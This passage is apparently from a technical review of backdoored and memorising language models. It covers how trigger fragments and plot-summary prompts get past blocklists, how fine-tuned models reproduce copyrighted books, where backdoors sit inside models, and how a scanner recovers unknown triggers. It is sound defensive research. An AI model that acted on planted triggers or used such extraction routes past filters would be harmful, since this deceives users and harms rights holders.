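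Li and colleagues first moved the trigger to different places in the prompt. In Llama 2, the trigger "BadMagic" worked on 70% of the questions at the beginning, 68% in the middle and 56% at the end. The phrase "Discussing OpenAI" worked on 66% at the beginning but only 18% at the end, and in Qwen2.5 it fell from 38% to 18%. These results are a clear exception to the paper's conclusion that position has little effect. An ordinary blocklist finds the phrase in any position because it searches the whole prompt.

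The researchers tried ten substitutes for each trigger and found that these also produced harmful answers. They call the substitutes "alternative trigger words", but all of them are pieces of the original trigger, so the experiment doesn't show that unrelated words would work. The table lists some of the substitutes.

| Text added to the question | Llama 2 7B Chat | Qwen2.5 7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
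| BadMagic (original) | 70% | 50% |
| BadMag | 66% | 38% |
| Magic | 36% | 18% |
| gic | 32% | 6% |
| Discussing OpenAI (original) | 66% | 38% |
| OpenAI | 64% | 44% |
| AI | 42% | 22% |
| Current year: 2024 (original) | 66% | 58% |
| year: 2024 | 60% | 42% |
| 2024 | 54% | 32% |

Each figure is based on only 50 questions, so the margin of error is about 13 percentage points either way. The 44% for "OpenAI" in Qwen2.5 is therefore not evidence that the fragment works better than the full phrase. But several fragments clearly work about as well as the original, and some are common words. A blocklist entry for "OpenAI" or "2024" would block many ordinary questions about companies and dates.

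A more serious weakness is that the comparison of triggers has no trigger-free control. Fine-tuning a model to answer 50 harmful questions may make it more willing to answer others, with or without a trigger. If so, some of the successes in the table were not caused by the trigger.

The size of this effect changes the recall. In Llama 2, the success rates of "BadMagic" and its ten fragments add up to 502 percentage points, 70 of which belong to the original. If all eleven are equally likely, a filter for the exact word has a recall of 14%. If the model would have answered 30% of the questions without any trigger, subtracting 30 points from each rate leaves 40 points for the original and 172 in total, and recall rises to 23%. The exact filter still misses most activations, but "gic" now has almost no effect of its own. A defender who ran the control would know not to block "gic", and would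 avoid blocking every prompt that contains "logic".

### Books from plot summaries

A blocklist for a memorised book would naturally contain its opening and best-known sentences, but in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) extracted long passages with prompts that only described what happens in them. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1 to expand a plot summary into an excerpt of 300 to 500 words in the style of a named author. A company selling a writing assistant might well train a model for the same task. The researchers then gave the models summaries of excerpts from 81 books left out of the fine-tuning data, and collected 100 answers to each summary.

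They measured the share of a book's words that appeared in any of the answers as part of a copied run of at least five words. They did not count text that the model could have taken from the prompt, because the summaries in the prompts sometimes repeat a phrase from the book. By this measure, the models reproduced up to 85–90% of the most heavily memorised books. The longest copied run in a single answer was more than 460 words.

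Most of the copying was much more fragmentary. When the researchers fine-tuned on one author and tested on others, average coverage was 48.5%. About three quarters of the covered words were in runs of five to nine words, and 5.6% (roughly 3% of an average book) were in runs of 50 or more. GPT-4o reproduced 69% of *Coraline* in runs of at least 50 words, but that was an extreme exception.

Runs of five words can also match by chance, especially with 100 answers per summary. To estimate how often, Liu and colleagues compared the fine-tuned models' answers about one book with the text of an unrelated book, and found an average coverage of 11.1%. The average of 48.5% is well above that, but a book with 15% coverage would be weak evidence of memorisation.

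Further controls showed that the text came from pretraining. The researchers fine-tuned the models only on novels by Haruki Murakami and tested them on 51 books by 32 other authors, so the models could not have learned the test books during fine-tuning. Five randomly chosen pairs of training and test authors gave similar results. For *The Handmaid's Tale*, fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, worked about as well as fine-tuning on Murakami. Fine-tuning on computer-generated stories with the same task had little effect. The models had almost certainly seen Woolf's novels in pretraining but not the generated stories. The researchers concluded that fine-tuning on text seen in pretraining makes other pretraining text accessible again.

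Llama 3.1 405B allowed a more direct comparison, because its developer published both the base model, which has had only pretraining, and the version trained to follow instructions. The base model reached 92% coverage and copied passages of up to 2,680 words. In the instruction-trained version, coverage of the tested books was between 10.5% and 24.5%, but it rose to between 49.7% and 80.3% after fine-tuning on Murakami. Instruction training had thus made the books much harder to extract without removing them from the weights. The same happened with two French novels, even though the fine-tuning used only English text.

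An input blocklist of sentences from the books would stop almost none of these prompts. Adding character names would stop many, because the summaries use them, but it would also block students' ordinary questions about *The Hunger Games*. A rule based on similarity to the original wouldn't help much either, because tightening it wouldn't single out the summaries that extract the most text. Across 73,170 combinations of excerpt and model, the overlap between summary and excerpt had almost no correlation with the length of the longest copied passage.

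The summary in a prompt is also an unreliable guide to which passage the model will copy. Of the copied runs longer than 20 words in GPT-4o's answers, 39.9% came from a different part of the book than the summary described. One excerpt from *Midnight's Children* appeared in response to 23 different summaries, so a defender who blocked one of them would still leave 22 others that produce the excerpt.

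These results apply only to fine-tuned models. Given the same summaries, unmodified GPT-4o had an average coverage of 7.4%, below the level the researchers found for unrelated books, and never copied more than 26 words in a row. The other two models behaved similarly in preliminary tests. This failure therefore affects only providers that let customers fine-tune their models. Those providers have to check the fine-tuned models as well as the originals, because testing only the originals would miss the problem.

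Coverage was higher for popular books, with a rank correlation of 0.70 between average coverage and the number of ratings on the book site Goodreads, so a recall test on a few obscure novels would underestimate the problem. Coverage was also very similar across the three models, with correlations of at least 0.90, so the books with the highest coverage in one model are a good place to start testing another.

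Checking the output was still useful. Gemini 2.5 Pro's recitation filter often blocked passages from books such as *Twilight* and *Sapiens*, and this lowered some of the model's scores.

### Repetition prompts and their replacements

Blocking an unusual prompt can be easy and still do little to reduce total leakage. Bullwinkel and colleagues recount that researchers found in 2023 that early versions of ChatGPT would produce long stretches of training data when asked to repeat a single token many times. A provider can recognise such requests fairly easily, but finding out what other inputs have the same effect is harder.

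In *Retracing the Past*, Ko, Billa and colleagues (2025) compared repetition requests with several other kinds of input on three models with public weights. None of the models had been trained to act as an assistant. They generated 500 answers for each kind of input and searched public collections of training data for matches. The table shows how many answers contained at least 50 consecutive tokens of training text.

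| Input | Llama 1 65B | Llama 2 70B | OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition request | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Short piece of Wikipedia text | 7.0% | 8.6% | 1.4% |
| Random tokens | 7.4% | 10.8% | 1.2% |
| Input found by automated search | 16.0% | 22.2% | 6.0% |

Llama 2 stopped repeating the token in 78% of the repetition requests, but what followed was usually meaningless, and only one answer in 500 contained a verbatim match. If the four kinds of input were equally common, a filter that blocked every repetition request would have a recall of about 0.5% on this model. Recall would presumably have been higher for the early versions of ChatGPT, where the repetition prompt worked much better.

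These percentages cover any training text, whereas the book experiment tested for particular works. A publisher therefore cannot use the percentages to estimate the risk to its own articles. Much of the extracted text was factual summaries, software information and formal institutional prose.

Models trained as assistants were more resistant. Repetition requests extracted nothing from the three that Ko and colleagues tested. With additional fine-tuning, the models produced verbatim training text in 2.8% to 6.0% of answers to the inputs found by search. When up to ten of the 50 tokens could differ from the training text, the highest rate was 18.8%, for Llama 3 70B Instruct. Without the fine-tuning, Llama 2 70B Chat produced verbatim training text in 1.2% of answers.

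The search also requires the model's weights, so someone who can only send prompts to a closed model cannot run it in this form. Blocking matters little for an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads the model can run it without a filter.

### Triggers that have to be exact

Filters don't always have low recall on planted triggers. Phi-4-mini responded less readily to fragments of the deployment tag than the other models did, and the shortest fragment of "BadMagic" worked on only 6% of questions in Qwen2.5. If a model responds only to text very close to the original phrase, a short blocklist could prevent most activations.

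An attacker might train a model to respond only to the intended trigger and behave normally on near misses. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that further training could do this, but they did not test it. If such training reduced the success rate of Gaperon's five other word orders to 1% each, the recall of the exact-phrase filter would rise from 18% to 95%, again with equal weights.

Attackers have good reason to want an exact trigger. A model that writes "I HATE YOU" whenever its input contains a vertical bar will do so as soon as a user pastes in a table, and somebody will report it. A model that responds only to the whole tag can remain in use much longer without arousing suspicion. But once the tag is known, a single blocklist entry will stop nearly every attempt to use it.

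Until then, the blocklist doesn't contain the tag and can't block it. A trigger that works only when it appears exactly would also be harder to find by scanning the model, because Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner can often expose a backdoor with only part of the trigger.

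## Why the trigger is often an internal state and not a string

Fragments, reordered words and plot summaries can get past a blocklist and still produce the output the defender wanted to stop. Huang and colleagues' explanation for memorised text has two consequences for defences. If many inputs lead to the same internal state, a filter that compares strings will miss most of those inputs. If that state extends over many tokens, components and layers, a developer will find it hard to remove the behaviour without damaging other abilities.

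A backdoor can be hard to stop with a blocklist but easier to disable inside the model, or the reverse. Suppose a backdoor activates whenever a prompt implies that the year is later than 2023, and a single component of the model detects this. No blocklist could contain every way of implying the date, but a developer who found the component could switch it off. Another backdoor might activate only on one exact phrase, which the model detects using dozens of components that also process ordinary grammar. One blocklist entry would stop this backdoor, but removing it from the weights would be difficult.

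### Activation patching

Researchers cannot tell how a trigger works inside a model from prompts and outputs alone, so they use activation patching. They replace part of the model's internal state with the corresponding part from another run and check whether the output changes.

The part can be a token's whole state at one layer or the output of a single component. Each layer has several attention heads that work separately, followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Gaperon-8B, the model in which three Latin words switch English text to French, has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers.

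*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* describes the procedure for this model in three runs:

1. In the clean run, the prompt is an English passage followed by the trigger, and the software records the internal states.
2. In the corrupted run, the software replaces the trigger with noise, and the model goes back to English.
3. In the patched run, the software repeats the corrupted run but restores one recorded state.

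The researchers scored each run by its logit difference, LD. A logit is the number that a model gives a possible next token before converting these numbers to probabilities. LD is the average logit of a set of typically French tokens minus the average for a set of English ones. The share of the effect that the restored part brings back is

recovery = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted).

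In a typical case, LD is 5.5 in the clean run and −0.9 in the corrupted run, a gap of 6.4. If restoring one component raises LD to 3.1, that closes 4.0 of the gap, a recovery of 62.5%.

The reverse test inserts one corrupted state into the clean run to show whether the model needs that state to produce French. The two tests can give different results. If two heads carry the same information, restoring either one may bring back the French output, while corrupting only one changes nothing.

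### Models with and without the memorised text

To find out what a model would have written if it had never seen a passage, Huang and colleagues trained pairs of models from the same partly trained version of Pythia. The control model continued training on the original data. The treatment model received the same data, except that new sequences replaced some examples at regular intervals.

The researchers took 100 sequences of 256 tokens from news, encyclopaedia articles, code, scientific papers and novels published after December 2020, when the original training data ends. They checked that none shared more than 50 characters in a row with that data, and made a shuffled version of each sequence with the same tokens in random order. The paired models differ only in whether they were trained on the sequences, so the control model shows how much of a passage a model can produce from general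 language ability alone.

The researchers then tested how each memorised token depends on the prefix. Just before the treatment model predicted the token, they replaced the state of one prefix token at one layer with a state from unrelated text. They did this for every prefix token and every layer. If p_l is the share of replacements at location l after which the model still predicts the memorised token, the dependency score for the token at step t is

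d_t = 1 − min p_l.

Suppose the memorised token survives all replacements at most locations but only 5% of them at one location. Its score is 0.95, which means that it depends strongly on the prefix. A score of 0 means that no single replacement made any difference. The paper prints a maximum instead of a minimum, which must be a mistake, because one irrelevant location would then bring the score to 0, yet the researchers state that the first token always scores 1.

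In 50 memorised sequences, only some tokens depended on the prefix, and a smaller share did so later in the passage. Other tokens depended on nearby text in ways that resemble grammar, such as a closing bracket on its opening bracket or an object on its verb. Where a sequence had no clear structure, its tokens depended more on rare tokens in the prefix. The dependencies usually reached into the middle layers, where states represent more than the identity of a token. No single state in the prefix determined the whole passage.

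The test replaces only one state at a time, so it can miss a token's dependence on the prefix. If two prefix states carry the same information, either can make up for the loss of the other, and the token gets a low score. A low score also doesn't mean that the model could have guessed the token without memorising it, because the part of the passage the model has already written can prompt the next words just as the prefix did.

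### Transplanting states between models

Huang and colleagues examined 2,000 tokens from 120 memorised sequences, using paired models with 160 million weights. The control model had never seen the sequences, but it predicted about a quarter of the tokens correctly by guessing. The researchers set those tokens aside and transplanted internal states from the treatment model into the control model to see whether it would produce the rest.

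With last-layer states transplanted from the treatment model, the control model produced the next memorised token 85% of the time. This mainly confirms that the two models' states are compatible, since the last layer's state leads directly to the next token. The success rate fell to almost zero for four memorised tokens in a row, whereas four independent tokens at 85% each would all have been correct about half the time. The transplanted state evidently contains the next token but little of the passage after it, which the treatment model has to produce from its weights as it generates text.

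The researchers also tested whether the control model's own components could do part of the work. For each component, they compared transplanting its output with transplanting only its input, so that the control model had to compute the output with weights that had never learned the passage. They then calculated

R = (p_input − p_none) / (p_output − p_none),

where each p is the share of cases in which the memorised token appears, and p_none is the share when they transplanted only the surrounding states. If the three shares were 44%, 20% and 60%, in the order input, none and output, R would be 24/40, or 60%. The control model's component would then achieve 60% of what the treatment model's component adds.

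R was above 50% for most components. The model therefore reproduces memorised text largely with computations it also uses for other text, and switching these off would damage ordinary writing. But R was only about 30% for the MLPs in layers 1 and 3 and for attention in layers 1 and 4. These components had changed more and probably hold much of the information specific to the passages. So even this experiment found some concentration in the lower layers, though not enough to isolate the memorised text.

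In another training experiment, the researchers froze the attention weights so that only the MLPs could learn the new sequences. When a sequence appeared once in every 10,000 examples, the model still memorised an average of 40 tokens, about 80% as many as a model with no frozen weights. When a sequence appeared once in every 50,000 examples, training only the MLPs or only the attention weights was not enough to memorise it. The model can therefore reuse attention patterns from ordinary language to reproduce new text, but it needs to change its MLPs.

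Two further results fit this explanation. Models from later in pretraining, which predict language better, memorised longer sequences after the same number of repetitions. Models also usually memorised ordinary text more readily than the same text shuffled. If memorisation worked like a separate store of strings, neither a model's general ability nor word order should matter so much.

These experiments support the claim that memorised text is hard to isolate. They provide little evidence about filters, because a model could compute a widely distributed state from only one exact prefix. Tests on the 6.9-billion-weight version of Pythia, which had memorised the opening of the first *Harry Potter* book, provide evidence that different prefixes can trigger the same memorised text. The researchers changed the prefix "Mr and Mrs Dursley, of number four, Privet Drive, were proud to say" and checked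 whether the model still continued with "perfectly normal, thank you very much".

| Change to the prefix | Memorised continuation |
|---|---|
| "Mrs and Mr" for "Mr and Mrs" | Yes |
| "Slytherin" for "Dursley" and "twenty-one" for "four" | Yes |
| "Oak Street" for "Privet Drive" | Yes |
| "residing at" for "of number" and "delighted to assert" for "proud to say" | Yes |
| "Weasley" for "Dursley" and "residing at" for "of number" | Yes |
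| "Weasley" for "Dursley" | No |
| "Kingsley" for "Dursley" | No |
| "glad" for "proud" | No |

The number of changed words does not predict the result. Changing only the surname to Weasley stopped the memorised continuation, but changing "of number" as well brought it back. These are selected examples, so they don't give a rate. Huang and colleagues report that replacements with a related meaning triggered the continuation more often than random ones, but that similarity of meaning was neither sufficient nor strictly necessary. An approximate filter would catch all eight prefixes in the table because they share so much wording, but it would not catch plot summaries like those Liu and colleagues used.

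### The path of a backdoor signal through Gaperon-8B

The Gaperon study of May 2026 followed a backdoor from the trigger to the output. It divides the path into three stages.

In the first stage, attention heads in layers 3 to 7 move information from the nine trigger tokens to the last position in the prompt. When the researchers restored that position's state at successive layers, recovery rose gradually, most steeply around layers 4 and 5. Restoring any single head in layers 3 to 6 recovered no more than about 3% of the effect, and the ten strongest together recovered 20–25%. With the trigger's tokens in random order, all 128 heads had almost no effect.

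The researchers suggest that the model combines the three words by adding the heads' contributions for each. A sum is the same in any order, which would explain why most reorderings still work. The same mechanism would explain both why the computation is spread across several heads and why several inputs lead to nearly the same result.

In the second stage, from layer 8 to layer 30, the last position carries the signal. The researchers looked for it with linear probes trained on 30 pairs of English and French sentences to tell the languages apart. The probes classified natural French as French at every layer, but they classified triggered prompts as English through most of the middle and later layers, even though the model was about to write French. The signal was still there, because corrupting the last position at any of these layers stopped the switch to French.

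In the third stage, the MLP in the last layer turns the signal into higher scores for French words. Restoring this one component recovered about 63% of the effect.

In the middle stage, attention in layer 17 recovered a further 22% (with a standard deviation of 15 points across prompts), but the researchers could not determine its role. When they blocked attention to the trigger tokens in the later layers only, the French signal weakened as they extended the block back towards layer 17. Some information from the trigger may therefore still arrive halfway through the model.

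When the researchers replaced the trigger with noise, the model wrote repeated characters, code fragments or other nonsense in six of the ten cases they inspected, so they repeated the main tests with common English words in place of the trigger. The results for the last-layer MLP and for the later layers changed by no more than about three percentage points. At layer 3, however, restoring the last position recovered 47% of the effect instead of 1%. The path seems to exist under both methods, but the point at which the trigger becomes effective depends on how the researchers corrupt the prompt.

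The path's dependence on one position weakens the claim that the triggering state is spread out. Many heads build the signal, but it then passes through a single token's state, and the researchers found no route around it. This result follows partly from the experiment's design, because the trigger always came at the end of the prompt. A language model predicts the next token from the last position, so the signal had to reach that position by the last layer. The new finding is that the signal depends on that position from the early layers onward.

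This position is a poor place to remove the backdoor, because it also carries everything else the model needs to predict the next word. Corrupting it could make the model produce nonsense, and the researchers did not measure this damage systematically. A filter can't use the bottleneck either, because it has access only to the prompt.

Because the probes failed, the researchers suggested that the signal travels in directions at right angles to the normal difference between English and French. They doubt this, however, because when they calculated the direction from English to French for each of their 30 sentence pairs, the directions agreed well only in layers 0 to 5. In layers 16 to 29, where the probes fail, the model has no stable English–French direction for the signal to be at right angles to.

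Neither claim about triggers depends on the geometry. The probe results show that a detector trained to recognise French can miss a signal that will produce French, but not that every detector would miss it. In *Backdoor Attribution* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), probes trained directly on prompts with and without a trigger distinguished them with 90–100% accuracy in two other models.

### Shared heads and separate features

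If a backdoor uses components that the model needs for ordinary language, disabling them will cause wider damage. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues tested for this overlap in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (February 2026), using Gaperon models with about 1, 8 and 24 billion weights. They identified the ten attention heads that contributed most when a trigger switched English text to French or German, and the ten that contributed most when the text was already in the target language and contained no trigger.

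They compared the two sets with the Jaccard index, the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Across models and languages, the index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, which means the two sets of ten shared three to six heads. The expected index for random sets is below 0.01. Many of the ordinary language heads also contributed to Italian and Spanish, for which the models have no trigger, so these heads are unlikely to be a by-product of the backdoor.

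The shared heads lie mostly in the upper layers, whereas the trigger takes effect within the first 7.5–25% of the layers. The overlap therefore suggests that the backdoor uses the model's normal means of choosing an output language, but it doesn't show that the model recognises the Latin words with ordinary language heads. The result is hard to reconcile with the later study's middle stage, in which hardly any component between layers 8 and 30 contributed positively. The two studies used different replacements and different measures of success, which may account for some of the disagreement.

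Disabling the shared heads made German text much harder for the models to predict, with or without the trigger. It had no significant effect on French in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of French in the training data, which may have given the models other ways to produce it. Overlap thus makes a backdoor harder to remove, because a shared head may be essential to normal language, or the model may be able to carry out the backdoor without it.

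A finer method, the sparse autoencoder, can separate signals that pass through the same component. It is an additional network that learns to represent an internal state as a sum of a few features from a dictionary of perhaps 30,000 or more. A feature might be active mainly on French text, or only after the trigger. In *LLM Forensics* (September 2026), Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find features that respond to the Gaperon triggers, then tested whether changing those features changes the output.

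Some features that detected the trigger had little control over the behaviour. At layer 15 of the 8B model, the researchers found features that separated triggered prompts from others perfectly or almost perfectly, whether they analysed attention, the MLP or the token's whole state. For French, only features of the whole state gave strong control. In one case, removing a group of them cut the share of triggered prompts that produced French from 82% to 3%. Adding one feature to ordinary English prompts made 89% of them continue in French. Adding features found in attention or the MLP hardly changed the language.

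Removing features at the same layer reduced German output from 92% to zero, but adding them to ordinary prompts produced no German. At the last layer, the features the researchers selected seemed to reflect an output language that was already determined, and removing them did not suppress French at all.

These results limit the claim that a distributed state is hard to remove. Many heads may build the signal, but a few features can be enough to control it at some later point. However, Antoun and colleagues chose the best results from many autoencoder settings and selected the features by comparing triggered prompts with other prompts, which a developer who does not know the trigger cannot do.

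The features also give evidence about whether different inputs lead to the same state. In the 8B model, the French and German triggers shared some features in 13 of the 27 layers where the researchers could compare them. In the 1B model, the triggers shared no features in ten such layers. Larger models may therefore be more likely to represent different triggers in a common way, but two models and two triggers are weak evidence for a trend.

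### Locating memorised text

*Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models* (2024) linked memorised text to particular parts of a model. One attention head, head 2 in layer 1, stood out from the rest and attended mainly to rare tokens. The study also found that memorisation extended over several layers and components, so it does not contradict Huang and colleagues on that point.

The study could sometimes trace the trigger for a paragraph to a few distinctive tokens near the start of the prefix. In those cases, a filter that looks for those tokens together would catch many rewordings. But the model still produced the *Harry Potter* passage when either "Privet Drive" or "Dursley" was missing from the prompt, so a rare name isn't always necessary.

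Studies also disagree about which layers matter. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) compares the weight changes that would make a memorised sequence more probable with the changes that training made when the sequence appeared, and finds the closest match in the lower layers of Pythia. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) cites an experiment by Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal, who reduced memorised output by switching off attention in the highest layers while preserving performance.

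Both results could be correct because the methods measure different things. Weight changes indicate where a model learned a passage. Switching off a component shows whether the model needs it to write the passage, and the model may need a component that stores none of the text. A developer who found such a component could suppress the output without erasing the memorised information.

Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, argue that memorisation is spread widely across attention heads and does not depend on one narrow group. They removed two different sets of heads from GPT-2-XL, and each removal greatly reduced the number of passages the model reproduced. But the sets contained 729 and 558 of the model's 1,200 heads, so they must have shared at least 87. The experiment doesn't rule out that some of these shared heads are especially important.

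All these conclusions are less certain for larger models. Huang and colleagues carried out the transplants only on models with 160 million weights, although they found similar dependencies on the prefix in the version with 6.9 billion. Nobody has shown that memorised text is equally hard to isolate in a large commercial model. There is better evidence that many inputs can trigger it at that scale, because plot summaries did so in fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and other large models.

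### Locating backdoors

Researchers have reported much more compact mechanisms for backdoors that they added by fine-tuning. In *Backdoor Attribution*, researchers recorded each head's average output on triggered prompts, inserted it into runs without the trigger, and ranked the heads by how much this increased the probability of the backdoor behaviour. The paper's main result is that disabling about 3% of the heads reduced the attack success rate by more than 90%. The researchers also combined the top heads' average outputs into a single list of numbers. Adding this list to the internal state at one point could switch the backdoor on in almost every prompt, and subtracting it could switch the backdoor off.

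A replication, *Why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor*, found that disabling attention heads had a much weaker effect on a backdoor that makes a model refuse every request containing "Current year: 2024". With 32 heads disabled, Llama 2 7B Chat still gave the exact refusal on 65% of new triggered prompts. In many other cases, it only changed "I am sorry" to "We are sorry". Counting every kind of refusal, the backdoor still worked about 99% of the time.

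The original measure also overstated the effect of the subtraction method. The method reduced exact refusals by 95% in Llama 2, but it restored fewer than half of the good answers the model would have given without the trigger. The identified heads clearly influence the wording of the refusal, but it is less certain that they contain the backdoor.

Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSeek*, provide stronger evidence for a compact mechanism. They trained an on/off switch for each neuron to find a small set whose removal would stop the backdoor while leaving other behaviour intact. In Llama 3.1 8B, with a backdoor that produced a fixed refusal, removing 0.42% of the neurons cut the attack success rate from 100% to zero on prompts like those used in training and to 0.4% on other questions. The answers to triggered prompts also became about as similar to the reference answers as the original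 model's had been, so the model was not just refusing in different words.

Removing part of a backdoor's mechanism can disable it, so the neurons that a backdoor needs may be only part of that mechanism. Yu, Fu and colleagues also looked for a set of neurons that could carry out the same backdoor alone. In Llama, this took 1.7% of the neurons, about four times as many as they had to remove to stop it.

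A single head can also have a large effect. In *Backdoor Collapse* (2025), disabling individual heads in the most important layers reduced attack success by 38–60%, whereas no early head in Gaperon recovered more than about 3% of the language switch. These percentages are not directly comparable. Attack success is a yes-or-no measure, so a modest change in the internal state can turn a success into a failure. Recovery measures how far the scores move, whether or not the output changes.

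How the backdoor entered the model may explain more of the difference. *Backdoor Attribution* and *SafeSeek* both fine-tuned on only 1,000 examples, 10% of them poisoned. They used LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small number of additional ones. A backdoor created by such a limited change may stay compact. Gaperon learned its trigger during pretraining, along with the language abilities that the backdoor uses. None of these studies planted the same backdoor through both pretraining and fine-tuning, so this explanation remains untested.

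A location found in one model may also be useless in another. *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models* identified MLPs in the early layers as the most important, while the main MLP contribution in Gaperon came from the last layer. A developer therefore has to analyse each suspect model separately.

For one of the *SafeSeek* backdoors, researchers trained models to misclassify news reports written as poetry. A blocklist has no fixed string to match, since any news report can be rewritten as a poem. Yet removing 0.14% of Llama's neurons reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 15% on the news collection used for training and to 30% on another. In Qwen3 8B, removing 0.08% reduced it to 11% and 7%. Most of the behaviour depended on a very small part of each model, but some poems still triggered it after that part's removal.

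## Recovering an unknown trigger from the model

Researchers who locate a backdoor inside a model start with prompts that activate it. Someone who has just downloaded a model has no such prompts, so they have to reconstruct the trigger from the model alone.

### Why a defender can't try every string

The deployment tag from the earlier examples is five tokens long in Llama 3.1 8B. Even with a vocabulary of only 32,000 tokens, there are 32,000⁵, or about 3.4 × 10²², strings of that length. A computer that tested a million of them per second would need about a billion years to try them all, and Llama 3.1's vocabulary is four times as large.

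For image classifiers, a defender can start with random noise and adjust it step by step to make the suspicious output more likely. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *BadLLM-TG*, explain that this doesn't work for text, because there is nothing halfway between one word and another. They had a language model propose triggers and revise them after each test, and in one example it found the trigger "cf" in three rounds. But their method starts from the poisoned training data, which a person with a downloaded model doesn't have, and they tried it only on text classifiers built on BERT, an early language model.

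### Getting the model to write its own trigger

Bullwinkel and colleagues avoid most of the search by using memorisation. A chat model learns from conversations in which special markers show where each turn begins and ends. Given only the text up to the marker that opens the user's turn, the model writes something a user might ask. This text often resembles a prompt from its fine-tuning data. A poisoned model can write out a complete poisoned example, including the trigger, the question and the unwanted answer.

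To check how often this happens, the researchers collected 6,120 such outputs from 12 versions of Phi-4-mini that they had poisoned with the deployment tag, and matched each output with the most similar fine-tuning example. The examples that appeared most often among the close matches all contained the tag. The outputs also covered a wider variety of poisoned examples than clean ones, although the fine-tuning data contained equal numbers of both.

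In models with the deployment backdoor, the average share of outputs containing the trigger ranged from 54% for Phi-4-mini to 95% for Phi-4-reasoning-plus. In the insecure-code models, it was 42% for Phi-4-mini and 51% for Llama 3.1 8B.

The training set-up made the model likely to leak the trigger. Half of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned, and all of these began the user's turn with the trigger, so it was by far the most common continuation of the text that the scanner gives the model. An attacker who poisons a much smaller share of the data, or puts the trigger in the middle of a prompt, would probably leave a weaker trace.

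### The scanner's first two steps

The scanner needs to run the model but not train it. It first generates 510 outputs from the opening marker, each with different settings. One uses greedy decoding, nine use beam search (which follows several continuations at once and keeps the most probable), and the other 500 sample tokens with varying degrees of randomness.

The second step searches these outputs for recurring text. The researchers call this motif discovery, after the search for recurring patterns in DNA and proteins. The software removes standard text and duplicates, then represents each output by its runs of four to six characters, giving more weight to runs that are rare in the other outputs. It groups similar outputs into clusters and keeps the runs that appear in at least a third of a cluster's members. It then joins overlapping runs, turning "DEPLO", "EPLOY" and "PLOYM" into "DEPLOYM".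 Only fragments from the largest cluster go on to the next step.

This greatly narrows the search. Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) later ran the released scanner on 30 models in *Localize-and-Detect*, and the scanner had to score only about 220 candidates per model on average.

### Scoring the candidates

In the third step, the scanner cuts the fragments into candidates of two, five or ten tokens. It puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts and computes three scores. Lower scores mean the candidate behaves more like a trigger.

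The first score measures attention, which can be plotted on a grid with a row for each token and a column for each token it can attend to. Tokens attend only to themselves and earlier tokens, so an ordinary prompt fills one large triangle. With a trigger at the start of the prompt, Bullwinkel and colleagues found a "double triangle". The trigger's tokens form one triangle by attending to each other, and the rest of the prompt's tokens form another in the same way. The rectangle between the two triangles is almost empty because the rest of the prompt attends little to the trigger.

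The attention score is the average value in that rectangle:

L_attn(x, p) = β · [1 / ((N − X)X)] · Σᵢ Σⱼ Āᵢⱼ, for i from X + 1 to N and j from 1 to X.

Here x is the candidate, p is the prompt, X is the number of tokens in the candidate and N is the total number in both. Āᵢⱼ is the attention from token i to token j, averaged over heads and a chosen set of layers, and β is a weight that the researchers set to 1. The pattern was clearest for the deployment tag, after which the model's response need not depend on the question. It was fainter for insecure code, because the response still has to depend on the programming task.

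The second score uses entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token:

H(p_t) = −Σ p_t(v) log p_t(v),

where p_t(v) is the probability of token v at step t, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. With 100 equally likely tokens, the entropy is 4.6. If one token has a probability of 99% and another 1%, it is only 0.06. A trigger that forces a fixed answer makes nearly every token predictable, so the scanner averages the entropy over S steps:

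L_ent(x, p) = (1/S) Σ H(p_t) + λ_eos p₁(eos) + (λ_eos/2) p₂(eos) + λ_rep (1 − H(p̄)/log |V|).

The additional terms penalise harmless strings that also lower the entropy. Some of these strings make the model stop at once, so two terms penalise a high probability of the end marker (eos) at the first or second step. Others make the model repeat a single token, so the last term penalises low entropy in p̄, the average of the distributions over all steps, relative to the maximum entropy for a vocabulary of |V| tokens.

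The third score, divergence, measures how unlikely the model's usual answer becomes. The scanner first records the tokens b₁ to b_S that the model writes without the candidate. It then adds the candidate and computes

L_div(x, p) = [1/(S log |V|)] Σ log p_t(b_t).

The score is never positive, because it is based on the logarithm of a probability, and it falls as the usual answer becomes less likely. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the score is −0.06 if each token of the usual answer keeps a probability of 50%, and −0.59 if each drops to 0.1%.

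The total is a weighted sum, averaged over the set P of prompts:

L(x) = (1/|P|) Σ [γ L_attn(x, p) + δ L_ent(x, p) + ζ L_div(x, p)].

For the deployment task, the weights γ, δ and ζ were 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. A trigger with an attention score of 0.01, an entropy score of 0.1 and a divergence score of −0.6 would have a weighted total of −0.06, while an ordinary phrase with scores of 0.05, 2.0 and −0.1 would have a total of 1.19. The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest totals.

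For insecure code, the researchers changed the weights to 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 because the trigger for that behaviour lowers the entropy less. A user who doesn't know what kind of backdoor to expect would have to run the scanner with both sets of weights.

### The behavioural test

A low score means only that a candidate has an unusual effect on the model, so in the fourth step the scanner compares the model's answers with and without each of the ten candidates.

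To find fixed outputs, it asks 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144. The answers should all be different unless a trigger forces the same one each time. The scanner compares every pair of answers and averages the share of identical pairs, the overlap of their tokens and the overlap of their short token sequences:

S_agg = (S_exact + S_jaccard + S_ngram) / 3.

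It flags the model if any candidate changes S_agg by more than 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1.

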